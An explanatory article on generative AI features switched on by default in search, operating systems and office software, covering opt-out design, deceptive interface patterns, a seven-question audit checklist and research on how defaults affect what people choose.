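# Generative AI switched on by default in operating systems, search and productivity software

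## What it means to switch AI on by default

Generative AI is software that composes text, images or other material in answer to a request. In the first years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people who wanted generative AI mostly got it from a website or an app. Since 2024, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta have also put it into products people already used, such as search engines, phones, email, word processors and messaging apps. Often users didn't have to request it. After an update, a machine-written summary appeared above their search results or email thread.

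A default is the setting a product has before anyone changes it. A feature is default-on if it is active for a user who has made no choice about it, like the spell checker that underlines mistakes the first time a word processor is opened. An opt-out feature runs until the user turns it off, while an opt-in feature, such as live location sharing in a messaging app, stays off until the user turns it on. Default-on features are usually opt-out, but a feature can be on by default and have no off switch.

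Asking first means the product sets no default and makes the user choose yes or no before the feature runs, as a phone does when a new app tries to use the camera. If the user can only say yes, the feature is on by default, even though the product announces it. In March 2025, iPhone owners who installed the iOS 18.3.2 update saw a welcome screen for Apple Intelligence, Apple's suite of AI features. According to MacRumors' *PSA* (2025), the only option was "Continue", and tapping it turned the suite on, even for people who had earlier turned it off.

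Bundling is supplying two products together, as a hotel does when the room rate includes breakfast. Tying, in competition law, is the stricter practice of making one product available only with another. Google's dealings with American schools in 2026 show that a product can become opt-in and still be harder to refuse. In August Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many school pupils, and teachers and parents objected. Ortutay (2026), in *Google will cut off search access for students*, reported for the Associated Press that Google announced a change on 3 November. Gemini would be off for pupils until a school's administrators turned it on, but Google Search would be off as well, and schools that refused the AI tools would go without Search. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, put the start of the new arrangement in 2027. On paper the change makes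 the AI tools opt-in, but it also makes them harder to refuse. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called it coercion. Google's answer was that schools were getting "more choice, not less", a claim that Tangermann (2026) quoted and attacked in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*.

In a workplace or school, an administrator sets many defaults for everyone else, and the software company sets the administrator's defaults. When Google (2025) prepared to connect Gemini to its customers' mail, documents, calendars and stored files, it set the administrator control for that connection to on. An employee may therefore have a setting that neither the employee nor the employer considered.

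### Five things one update can switch on

"Turning on AI" can mean at least five separate things, and a single update may do several of them at once.

The smallest form of AI switched on by default is a button. Microsoft has put one for Copilot, its AI assistant, in the Windows taskbar and inside Word and Excel, as Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools* describes. The button produces nothing until someone presses it, so the concerns are distraction, clutter, and whether the user can remove it. Turning off the AI features may not remove the button. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, explained that the Gemini icon stays in the inbox after a user disables Gmail's AI features, and answers any message with an error.

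Displaying AI output that the user did not ask for is a different step. Ellis had expected to ignore Gemini, since she writes her own emails and did not want to paste them into a chatbot, but it summarised her mail anyway. AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of Google Search results, also appear unasked, when Google's systems determine that they would help. This makes accuracy a concern, because someone searching for a bus timetable has not chosen to consult a chatbot and may be less on guard than someone who has. Google warns on its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the feature "can and will make mistakes".

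Software has to read an email thread to summarise it, including messages from people who may not use Gmail. This raises confidentiality questions about what material the model may process and whether a user who left the default setting unchanged had the right to share it. Features with the same name can differ a good deal in what they read. In May 2026, Google widened access to a version of Gmail's "Help me write" tool that imitates the user's style from past sent emails, according to Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026). The version that Google (2026) extended in November to all adult users of Workspace, its package of office software, is "non-personalized" and drafts from a prompt.

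Keeping data, or training on it, goes further than reading it. A company could process a message, return a summary and discard both, but it could also store the exchange or use it to adjust future models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, treats refusing AI features and refusing AI training as separate wishes in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), and a user may well have one without the other. Google uses people's searches, and the feedback they give, to develop generative AI in Search. On 30 November 2026 it announced a setting that will let people keep their Search history while refusing its use for training (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*). The setting covers Search, Maps and Shopping, applies only to future activity, and will arrive over the following months. A company can also keep data after a user has refused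 storage. Jackson (2026) reports in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, a lawyer's newsletter, that Google keeps every Gemini chat for 72 hours even with activity storage off, and for up to three years if human reviewers have already taken it. A later refusal mostly cannot undo training, because deleting a message does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

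The fifth thing is acting for the user. By September 2026 the Gemini panel in Workspace could "complete complex, cross-app tasks" (Li, 2026, *Google upgrades all Gemini side panels in Workspace*). A reader misled by a bad summary can still check the original, but a bad action changes something outside the conversation, for example by sending an invitation to the wrong people. The question then is how much authority the assistant has, including what it may do without confirmation, whether the user can reverse its actions, and whether a stranger's email could steer it.

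Companies do not always provide a separate switch for each of these. In Gmail, a single "smart features" checkbox controls both the AI summaries and the sorting of mail into tabs, which Gmail had long before Gemini.

### The main rollouts

Google tested AI Overviews in Search Labs, a programme of experiments that users chose to join. In May 2024 it began showing them to ordinary users in the United States, who could not "simply turn off" the feature (9to5Google, 2024). Leaving the experiment did not remove the overviews either, because they were now part of Search. Google has since introduced them country by country, reaching France on 22 July 2026, according to Linternaute's *AI Overviews* (2026).

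Apple changed Apple Intelligence from opt-in to on by default within a few months. When Apple released it with iOS 18.1 in October 2024, users had to turn it on. Starting with iOS 18.3 in early 2025, updating turned it on automatically on compatible devices, although Apple still labelled it a beta. TechSpot inferred that slow adoption had prompted the change, but Apple did not give that reason.

Google added Gemini to the paid Business editions of Workspace from 15 January 2025 and to the Enterprise editions from 29 January, according to Android Central's *Google drops a major Gemini update for Workspace Business and Enterprise users*. On 10 November 2026, Google began extending two Gmail features, thread summaries and "Help me write", to every Workspace user aged 18 or over.

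Microsoft added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions in January 2025 and raised their prices. Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in 2024 and brought it to European users in March 2025.

### What is on in late 2026

The table gives the position of a user who has never opened the settings.

| Product | What is active | Can the user turn it off? | According to |
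|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | AI Overviews, on searches that Google selects | No. A "Web" filter, applied after a search, shows plain links | Google |
| Gmail | Thread summaries and "Help me write", for adults whose smart features are on | Yes, and so can an administrator | Google |
| Apple Intelligence | The whole suite, on suitable devices | Yes in iOS 26; see below for iOS 27 | Consumer Reports, Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* |
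| Word and Excel in Microsoft 365 | Copilot | Yes, separately in each program | Consumer Reports |
| Meta's apps | Meta AI | Not as a whole | Consumer Reports |

Google's help page describes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search "like knowledge panels", the boxes of facts that appear beside some results. In October 2026, *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) still offered readers only workarounds. Linternaute told French readers that they could disable the feature, but this does not fit Google's account.

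The new features in the Gmail row depend on two defaults. Google describes them as on by default, but only for people who have smart features enabled. Jackson reports that this setting is itself on by default in the United States and off in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland. If he is right, the new features are on for Americans who have never changed their settings, but are much closer to opt-in for Germans, who must first turn on smart features.

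Apple's default is the hardest to establish. Consumer Reports and TechSpot both describe Apple Intelligence as on by default, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison's support page *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (28 August 2026) calls it opt-in. Manual do Usuário, a Brazilian technology site, wrote in June 2026 that users had until then been able to skip it while setting up or updating a device, which is hard to reconcile with the screen that offered only "Continue". These accounts may describe different software versions, or some may describe new phones and others updated ones. Manual do Usuário also reported that the first test version of iOS 27 had no off switch. First test versions often differ from the finished product, so administrators can check more reliably on a device running the released version.

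### The case for switching it on

Google's stated reasons are mostly about saving users effort. It presents the Gmail features as help with "an overflowing inbox", and justified connecting Gemini to mail and files by saying that switching between apps is tedious. When users asked in 2024 why they could not disable AI Overviews, Google replied that it had tested them extensively in Search Labs and wanted people to find information "quickly and reliably". Search Engine Roundtable reprinted the reply in *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* (2024) and doubted that it answered the question. For schools, Google also gave a technical reason, which TechRadar quoted in its headline, *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*.

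A more general argument for switching AI on by default is that most people never open a settings menu. A feature that ships switched off will reach few people besides enthusiasts, and those it would help most, such as someone who has to write formal letters in a second language, may never learn that it exists. Companies also improve software all the time without asking users. No email provider asks permission to improve its spam filter, and users would soon tire of being asked. Spam filters are a good precedent for the companies because they scan every message and act on some, and hardly anyone objects.

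The strength of the argument depends on what the update turns on. It is strong for a button and fair for an improvement that does an old job better. The spam filter is a persuasive example because its task is narrow and people know what it is for. Google's comparison of AI Overviews with knowledge panels is weaker, since an Overview composes new text while the older boxes mostly display stored facts. The precedent for filtering mail also doesn't extend to training on it or sending replies. Google itself keeps experimental "Alpha" features of Gemini in Workspace off until an administrator enables them, and warns that they "may not always get things right". Apple, by contrast, turned on a suite that it was still calling a beta.

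The point about settings menus also counts against the companies, because people who would never find the setting to turn a feature on will not find it to turn the feature off.

### Use and trust among Americans

Surveys give some idea of the public these features reach. For *Americans and AI 2026*, published by the Pew Research Center in June, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. Of these, 49% said they use AI chatbots, including 24% who use them daily, and 30% thought chatbots help their productivity, while 5% thought they hurt it. But 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, compared with 3% who expected it to become more secure. A CNN poll released the same day, as reported by Good Morning America, found that 69% trusted AI companies only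 a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.

Of the adults surveyed, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. That is 11 points more than use chatbots, so at least about one adult in nine reads AI summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10% were not sure whether they had read one. Built-in placement has less effect on the use of AI assistants. ChatGPT, which people generally have to seek out, is used by 44%, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot and 14% for Meta AI, all of which come inside widely used software.

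Pew did not ask whether people wanted these features on or off. Distrust of a company is poor evidence of whether people want any one setting on, because people use products from companies they distrust. In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 33% reported having used a chatbot, and the share without confidence in the companies was also 59%.

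## Checking whether users can turn the feature off

When a company says users can turn an AI feature off, it may mean one switch for the whole product, a dozen settings in different menus, or a filter that people must choose again for each search. Reviewers can find out which by turning the feature off and checking what it still does.

An auditor should test with three accounts, because a person who installed the product today, a person who has used it for years and a person who had already refused its AI may each see a different screen after an update. The auditor should also record the software version, country, device and date, since any of these can change the result.

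### Seven questions to ask

1. Does the company tell the user? The best notice appears inside the product when the feature starts, and explains what the feature reads and where to turn it off. A post on a company blog is much weaker. Education Week (2026) reported that Google had announced Gemini's arrival for pupils in a June blog post, which in Google's view gave schools time to prepare. But several administrators learned of the change only afterwards, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Both accounts can be true, since a public announcement may never reach the people who have to act on it.

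2. How many steps lead to the control? Start from the screen where the AI appears, count every tap, and compare the total with the number needed to turn the feature on. Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025), in *Imposing AI*, counted five steps to stop the social network X from training AI on a user's personal data. The count can mislead, because five clearly labelled steps may be easier than two behind a name nobody would guess. It helps to ask someone who doesn't know the product to find the setting, and to time them.

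3. Does one switch cover everything? List the AI features, turn off the main control, and look for each feature again. YouTube lets viewers turn off automatic dubbing for a single video, but Beignon and colleagues knew of no way to disable it altogether. The control works until the next video.

4. Does refusing AI cost the user an older function? Sometimes one setting controls both, as with Gmail's smart features. In other products the AI has moved into the old function's place. WhatsApp's search bar was for finding contacts and conversations, and now also leads to Meta's assistant. An auditor should list what people did with the product before the AI arrived, then try each task with the AI off.

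5. Does the choice last? Turn the AI off, install the next update, and look again. Companies can undo a refusal by accident: Tsai (2026), in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence*, a post on his blog about Apple software, links to his 2022 post about a bug that put users back into sharing their Siri recordings. The auditor should also ask about AI features that the company hasn't released yet. If a refusal covers only today's features, the user has to return to the settings whenever the company adds another.

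6. Does the control stop the processing, or only hide the result? An auditor can check whether AI models have gone from the device and whether the software still sends text to the company. Nobody outside can see what happens on the company's servers, so this question also needs a written answer from the company. Training needs its own check. The new Google setting described by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, concerns training, so a person who uses it will still see AI Overviews. Apple's AI features come with iOS 27 automatically, yet sharing data to improve Apple's models is opt-in, according to Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*.

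7. Can an administrator overrule the user, and can the software company overrule the administrator? An employee's refusal means little if the employer can reverse it without saying so. Administrators can also find that their own control does less than they expected. As Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains, people whose Search service is off still get AI Overviews, only without information from their accounts. The Los Angeles school district has reportedly used another company's app to block the overviews, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* Kelly Gonez, a member of the district's board, objected to vendors trying to override schools. Under Google's new arrangement, pupils at schools that refuse AI will see a message from their school that Search is unavailable, as McNeal reported. Many will presumably blame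 the school.

### What 90 screenshots showed

Beignon and two colleagues, who study how people use computers, are researchers in France. In early 2024 they noticed AI icons appearing across the software they used, and from September they saved screenshots and descriptions of every AI-related change they saw. They also asked colleagues, friends and family for examples, took some from social media, and posted requests on Mastodon from an account with over 1,000 followers. In four months they gathered 90 screenshots and descriptions from 53 interfaces, including products of Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. They accepted only features labelled as AI, in software that had previously worked without generative AI.

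Together, they then grouped examples that seemed to use the same method and gave the methods tags such as "takes up space", "magic" and "unremovable". Once they had settled on the tags, they applied them to every example. Finally, they compared the results with *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (2024), a classification of deceptive designs by Colin Gray and colleagues that aims to give regulators and academics a shared vocabulary.

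One strategy companies use is to make room for AI features at the expense of existing functions. In Notion, a note-taking program, pressing the space bar can open the AI assistant, although every other command needs a slash, so people start the assistant by mistake. The other strategy is to offer ways of refusing AI that do less than they appear to. Notion adds an "AI Summary" field to new databases, which users can "ignore" but, unlike other fields, cannot delete. Google Play offered to turn an AI feature off only temporarily.

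The second strategy is to present AI as magic, with sparkle icons and mauve colours, or as a colleague, with names like "Copilot" and "Companion". Beignon and colleagues argue that both portrayals protect the product from criticism. Nobody knows exactly what a magic trick was supposed to do, so it is hard to say that it failed. An assistant needs good instructions, so a bad result looks like the user's fault. The French search engine Qwant called its AI answers "flash" responses even though they appeared long after the ordinary results.

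In Gray and colleagues' terms, the first strategy manipulates the "visual choice architecture", meaning how a screen arranges the options, and the second is "emotional or sensory manipulation". Beignon and colleagues also matched their examples to narrower patterns.

| Pattern | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | Makes a distraction compete with what the user came to do | AI takes up nearly a third of Notion's toolbar |
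| Nagging | Interrupts the user again and again | Photoshop opens with a pop-up about generative AI, then shows a second prompt for the same feature |
| False hierarchy | Ranks one option above others that should be equal | Snapchat keeps its assistant above the user's conversations, and nobody can remove it |
| Adding steps | Makes a familiar task longer | Qwant puts its ordinary results below a large AI answer |
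| Bad defaults | Starts with a setting that is against the user's interests | Strava, a sports app, added AI comments to workouts with no way to turn them off |
| Cuteness | Wins trust with an appealing character | Polite, tireless assistants in many products |

This is a good list of things for an auditor to look for, but it is poor evidence of how common they are. The collection is a convenience sample of the apps that three people and their contacts happened to use, most of them American. Beignon and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore publish no counts or percentages. People who answer a call from an account about the limits of digital technology may also be more likely than most to send in designs that annoyed them. The paper describes no product that made refusal easy, and part of the collection was out of date by the time the paper was submitted.

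The researchers did not test users either, so they cannot say whether anyone noticed these designs or behaved differently because of them. They also did not investigate the designers' motives, which they accept may include making AI accessible to new people.

Beignon and colleagues started from the view that wider use of generative AI will do serious environmental harm, which is part of why they call an AI default a bad one. A reader who doubts this needs another reason to object to the default, such as privacy or accuracy. The study's observations don't depend on the environmental claim, since Snapchat's assistant can't be removed however much energy it uses.

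Beignon and colleagues also concede that the word "deceptive" fits only loosely. People generally know that they are using AI, and a stray click costs them no money. Their complaint is about pressure from companies that users cannot easily leave, rather than trickery. Which of these designs are unlawful is a separate question.

### The design of Firefox's AI Controls

Mozilla announced a different approach for its Firefox browser on 2 February 2026 in *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026). Since version 148, the desktop browser has had a settings page called AI Controls, with a single switch at the top labelled "Block AI enhancements". Turning it on removes the browser's current generative AI features and the pop-ups that promote them, and blocks AI features that Mozilla adds later. Mozilla promised that people's choices "stay in place across updates".

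Below the switch, five features each have their own menu: page translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggestions for grouping tabs, summaries of linked pages, and a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines the three settings in each menu. "Available" means that the user can see and use the feature, "Enabled" means that the user has opted in, and "Blocked" means that the feature is hidden and doesn't work. Blocking a feature that runs on the user's computer also deletes any model that Firefox had downloaded for it. A user can block everything and then restore one feature, such as translation.

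Firefox's AI controls do well on most of the audit's questions, but the design has weak points. The blocking switch is off by default, so people who never open the settings still see the AI features that Mozilla makes available. The switch also removes page translation, which Firefox has offered since 2023, so a user who only wants to get rid of chatbots may lose it unexpectedly. The wording is awkward too. On Mozilla's forum, one user said they would rather turn "enable AI enhancements" off than turn a block on, and wanted AI to be off by default. They also thought the separate menus should disappear once everything is off. Mozilla replied that it had deliberately kept them visible to allow more detailed choices.

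Mozilla also had to decide what counts as AI. Its controls don't cover older machine learning that ranks or classifies things. They also don't affect websites, search engines or outside AI services that browser extensions contact, so a Firefox user who has blocked everything will still see AI Overviews on Google.

### Four products in late 2026

Apple Intelligence used to have something close to Firefox's main switch. Before iOS 27, a user could turn it off in three taps, and the device then deleted its stored AI models, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison explained in August. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September. On its support page, Apple describes the new version of the suite as "automatically available" on suitable devices after the update, and lists no way to turn off the whole suite. It can use up to 14 GB of storage on the newest phones and 8 GB on older ones.

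The day after the release, the security researcher Dormann (2026) reported on Mastodon that the overall switch was gone and that updating turned the features back on for people who had disabled them. Apple's page is consistent with the first claim. Dormann is the only source for the second, which an auditor can test by updating a phone with Apple Intelligence turned off.

Users can still restrict individual features. Dormann found the controls in Screen Time, the settings parents use to limit children's phones. Turning off writing help this way takes seven actions, including opening the settings and first switching on a general restriction. Shanklin (2026), in *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features*, told readers that they have "a lot of control". This is compatible with Dormann's report because a phone can have many controls for individual features without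 having one that turns them all off.

It is hard to know what a combination of these settings does. A user can replace the new assistant, Siri AI, with "Siri Classic", but when Dormann did so, none of the settings below it changed, and he could not tell which arrangement involved less AI. It is also unclear how the new assistant gets switched on. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* says that after the update the phone will ask users whether to enable it, but Dormann described it as the default.

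John Gruber, a writer on Apple whom Tsai quotes, defended Apple's decision by comparing a request for a switch to turn off all of Apple Intelligence to a request for one to turn off Spotlight, the search tool built into Apple's devices. The comparison has some force, because dozens of features now rely partly on AI and many users won't think of them as one thing. Tsai replied that people can turn Spotlight off, and that this is good. Firefox is another reason to doubt Gruber's argument, since Mozilla faced the same problem on a smaller scale and solved it by treating generative AI as a separate category.

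Google Search still has no setting that turns off AI Overviews permanently, according to Google's help page, and the Web filter removes them from only one page of results at a time. Google was revising its Search settings when it last updated the help page, so this is worth checking again.

Users have found ways to avoid AI search results without an off switch. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, recommends adding "-ai" to a search, which works unless the search is about AI. She also gives six steps, including pasting in a line of code, for making the Web filter the default for searches typed into the address bar of Google's Chrome browser. The change applies only to that browser, so it won't help the same person on a phone app. After making it, Corbett also lost the top news stories, the boxes of facts from Wikipedia, many of the search bar's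 suggestions, and the ability to use the bar as a calculator.

The Web filter weakens Google's argument, quoted by TechRadar, that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". Google already produces a results page without an Overview and would only need to remember the user's choice. Tangermann calls an AI-free search "trivially easy" to provide, which is true of the bare list of links that Google already offers. Removing only the Overview and keeping the news and fact boxes might take more work, but Google has not explained why it would be impractical.

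Copilot in Windows is simpler in one respect, because in 2025 it was an ordinary app that users could uninstall and administrators could block. Uninstalling it does not remove every AI feature from the computer. Word and Excel have their own Copilot settings, and Beignon and colleagues found a separate AI feature, "Cocreator", in Paint. Microsoft changes Windows often, so an administrator should repeat all seven checks on a current machine.

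The table compares the four products. Its Firefox, Apple and Google entries are based on the makers' support pages unless another source is given. "Unclear" marks a point that needs a test on a device or an answer from the company.

| Question | Firefox on desktop | Apple Intelligence in iOS 27 | Google Search | Copilot in Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What notice do users get? | A public announcement; notice inside the browser is unclear | A support page, and a question about Siri AI, according to Engadget | The overview itself, in the results | A button in the taskbar |
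| How many steps to refuse? | Four, for everything | Seven for writing help alone, by Dormann's route | No setting; six steps for Corbett's workaround in Chrome | Uninstalling the app, as of 2025 |
| Is there one switch? | Yes, with a menu for each feature | No | No | No, other programs have their own AI |
| What older functions go? | Page translation, unless the user restores it | Unclear | With the Web filter, news and fact boxes, according to Corbett | Unclear |
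| Does the choice last? | Yes, and it covers future features | An earlier refusal did not, according to Dormann | Users have no choice to save | Unclear |
| Does processing stop? | The feature stops, and Firefox deletes downloaded models | Unclear | The Web filter changes what appears; training has a separate setting | Unclear |
| What can an administrator do? | Unclear | A parent can restrict features in Screen Time | Turning off the Search service leaves AI Overviews in place | Block the app, as of 2025 |

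## Reading a low opt-out rate

People leave a feature switched on for many reasons, so a low opt-out rate doesn't prove that users are happy with it, though the company may present it that way. Some users like the feature, some have no opinion about it, some dislike it but never get round to looking for the off switch, and some don't know the feature exists. The opt-out rate doesn't distinguish between these groups.

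Researchers call people's tendency to keep a preset option the default effect. They have measured it in pensions, organ donation and shopping, and more recently in software.

### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three causes: effort, implied endorsement and endowment.

Effort is the simplest reason people keep a default. Keeping it takes no work, while changing it takes time and often a decision that the person would rather avoid. A Columbia Business School article about research on defaults gives the example of clicking "next" during a quick software installation. Turning off AI features can take considerable effort, since Beignon and colleagues found friction even in apps that let users do so.

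Implied endorsement means people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. This depends on trust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the person or organisation behind them. Since most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, the effect may be weaker for an AI feature than for a pension plan that an employer picked.

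Endowment is the sense that one already has the default, so giving it up feels like a loss. This can work for or against a new software feature. Someone whose first phone came with AI summaries would be giving something up by turning them off. Someone who has used the same inbox for ten years may feel they have lost it when summaries are added, at least until they get used to the change.

The meaning of a low opt-out rate depends on why people keep the default. If the effort of changing the setting stops them, the low rate hides objections. If they treat the default as advice, they have accepted the feature, but perhaps because they misjudge the company's motives. Endowment is harder to judge, because people may have come to prefer the feature partly because it was on by default.

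### Pensions and organ donation

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after their employer began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, unless they declined. Many more employees took part under automatic enrollment, an increase that Jachimowicz and colleagues put at 50%.

The new employees' later behaviour is more useful for judging software. A substantial fraction kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the employer had preset, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. If the preset had matched what people wanted, more of the earlier employees would have chosen it. Madrian and Shea attributed the behaviour to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

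A software company can make the same comparison if a feature was opt-in before it was on by default, as Apple Intelligence was. If few people turned it on but almost everyone later left it on, the low opt-out rate is weak evidence of what they wanted. Employees kept a default that affected their retirement income, so it would be no surprise if people also kept one that affects only their inbox. But they may be more likely to turn off an unwanted AI button, because they see it every day, whereas a pension is easy to forget.

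The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in European countries where people have to sign up as donors and in those where people are donors unless they refuse. Between 4% and 28% of people had consented in the four opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in the seven opt-out countries. The Netherlands, then an opt-in country, had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the letters did not change the consent rate.

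Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment that is closer to a software setting. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state, and to confirm or change their status as organ donors with a click. The share who ended up as donors was 42% when the default was not to donate and 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% agreed to donate.

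In the experiment, 18% opted out when donation was the default, and 21% refused when they had to choose. The opt-out rate was a fair measure of objection there because everyone saw the question and could refuse with one click. In five of the seven opt-out countries, fewer than 1% of people had refused, but changing one's status could mean filling out forms, making phone calls and sending letters. These were different people from those in the experiment, and some of the difference may reflect real support for donation, but the effort of refusing and lack of awareness probably explain a good deal of it.

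An AI feature offered on a screen with equally visible "yes" and "no" buttons is like the experiment, while one controlled by a switch several menus down is more like the national registers.

Recorded consent can also overstate the effect of a default. After allowing for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised actual organ donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, a much smaller change than in recorded consent. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospitals and staff needed to obtain organs. Software has a similar gap between the number of accounts with a feature switched on and the number of people who use it.

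### How much default effects vary

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 participants, from studies that compared opt-out with opt-in. In yes-or-no decisions, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points. The effect varied a lot. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

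The effect of defaults was larger for consumer purchases, which suggests that it may be large for software too. It was also larger when the design implied a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. How easy it was to opt out made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against relying on this result. Two trained coders judged how strongly each cause was present in each study, which is imprecise, and few of the studies had made opting out much harder for some people than for others. Such differences do occur outside the laboratory. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

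*The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one of them with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Someone who has just installed an update and wants to get back to work is likely to decide quickly.

An auditor cannot find the true level of objection by adding 27 points to an opt-out rate, because the size of the effect depends too much on the product and the screen.

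### A default that people forgot to change

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a software setting. The researchers recruited 2,354 US desktop internet users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches for about two and a half months. Before the experiment, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

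The researchers offered one group of participants $10 to change their default search engine for two days, and guided them through the change. Among Google users, 81% accepted and moved to Microsoft's Bing. After the two days they could switch back, but the researchers neither reminded nor paid them to do so. Of those who had accepted, 66% were still using Bing a week after the start, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

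In an exit survey, 38% of those who had stayed with Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. Since 46% of the people who accepted the money were still on Bing two months later, this suggests that about 19% of those who accepted it stayed through forgetfulness or laziness. A company that saw only the 46% figure could easily have assumed that all of these users were satisfied.

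It was unusually easy for these people to opt out. They knew about the change because they had made it themselves, and they had recently seen where the setting was. Many users have neither advantage when an update turns on an AI feature.

Allcott and colleagues also fitted a model to the results, in which switching took negligible effort but 34% of users were persistently inattentive. If this holds for AI features, reminding people that the setting exists may achieve more than cutting the route to it from six taps to three. It may not hold where the setting is hard to find, and the researchers expect that switching could be harder on phones, which they did not study.

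The experiment also supports an argument for defaults. In another group, Google users accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose a search engine, with no payment tied to their choice. A third of those who had switched kept Bing, compared with only 1.2% of Google users who had to choose without the trial. Trying the product had changed people's minds, and a company could reasonably hope for the same with an AI feature that people would never have turned on themselves.

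These results may not carry over to generative AI features. Many people barely minded which search engine they used. A $1 payment was enough to raise Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks. People may feel more strongly about software that reads their email. The participants were also better educated and richer than American adults in general, and people who take online surveys for money may be quicker than most to change a setting for $10.

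### Firefox's 1%

Software companies rarely say how many people turn their AI features off, but Mozilla has. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), wrote on 25 August that about 1% of Firefox users had turned AI off completely in the months after the browser's blocking switch appeared, and that 3% had turned off specific features. "Almost nobody used it," he wrote. He had given CNET the same figures by June, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the 1% covered both mobile and desktop users.

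Enzor-DeMeo warned against concluding from the figures that people love AI, and cited the Pew survey on distrust of AI companies. In his view, the figures show that people value being able to opt out, even if they don't do it. He also wrote that users were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI, while most found value in features like translation.

His warning is sound, but his own explanation needs evidence too. Mozilla's figures don't distinguish people who are glad to have the switch but leave it alone from people who have never heard of it.

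Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*, so the 1% who have used the switch are about 2 million people. Everyone who complained online could be among them. The low rate therefore does not support the article's suggestion that most people who had demanded the switch either did not follow through or found some of the features useful.

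Firefox users are also unusual. The browser has just over 2% of the market, and most computers and phones come with a different one, so many of its users chose to install it. They are probably more willing than most people to change a setting. They were also more likely to hear about this one, because Mozilla promised the switch after a public backlash against its AI plans and the technology press covered the promise widely. This suggests that the same switch would have an even lower opt-out rate in a more ordinary product whose users objected just as much.

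Firefox's opt-out rate is a weak guide to products such as Google Search, where AI text appears without a request. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* quotes Jake Archibald, who leads Mozilla's work with web developers, as saying that all of Firefox's AI features would be opt-in. Someone who has never started the chatbot sidebar may see no reason to block it.

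The count may also miss some of the strongest objectors. Mozilla's *Manage technical and interaction data collection settings in Firefox* says that the company uses data from people's browsers to see which features are popular, and that users can turn this collection off. People who dislike AI on privacy grounds may be especially likely to do so. Enzor-DeMeo does not explain how Mozilla counted, so it is hard to know how much this matters. People who had already left for another browser do not count as opting out either. One of them was the web developer who writes hidde.blog, who was using a fork of Firefox, a separate browser built from the same code, with the AI taken out.

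### The arithmetic of an opt-out rate

To turn a feature off because they object to it, users have to know about it, find the control and carry the change through. The opt-out rate is therefore a product of four shares:

*opt-out rate = share of users who object × share of those who know of the feature × share of those who find the control × share of those who follow through*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 users object to a feature. Of these, 25% (50 users) know it is there, 40% of those (20) find the control, and 50% of those (10) turn the feature off. The opt-out rate is 1%, although 20% of users object.

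If instead everyone knows about the feature and turning it off takes no effort, the last three shares are 100%, and an opt-out rate of 1% means that 1% of users object. The company would see the same rate in both cases, although twenty times as many users object in the first.

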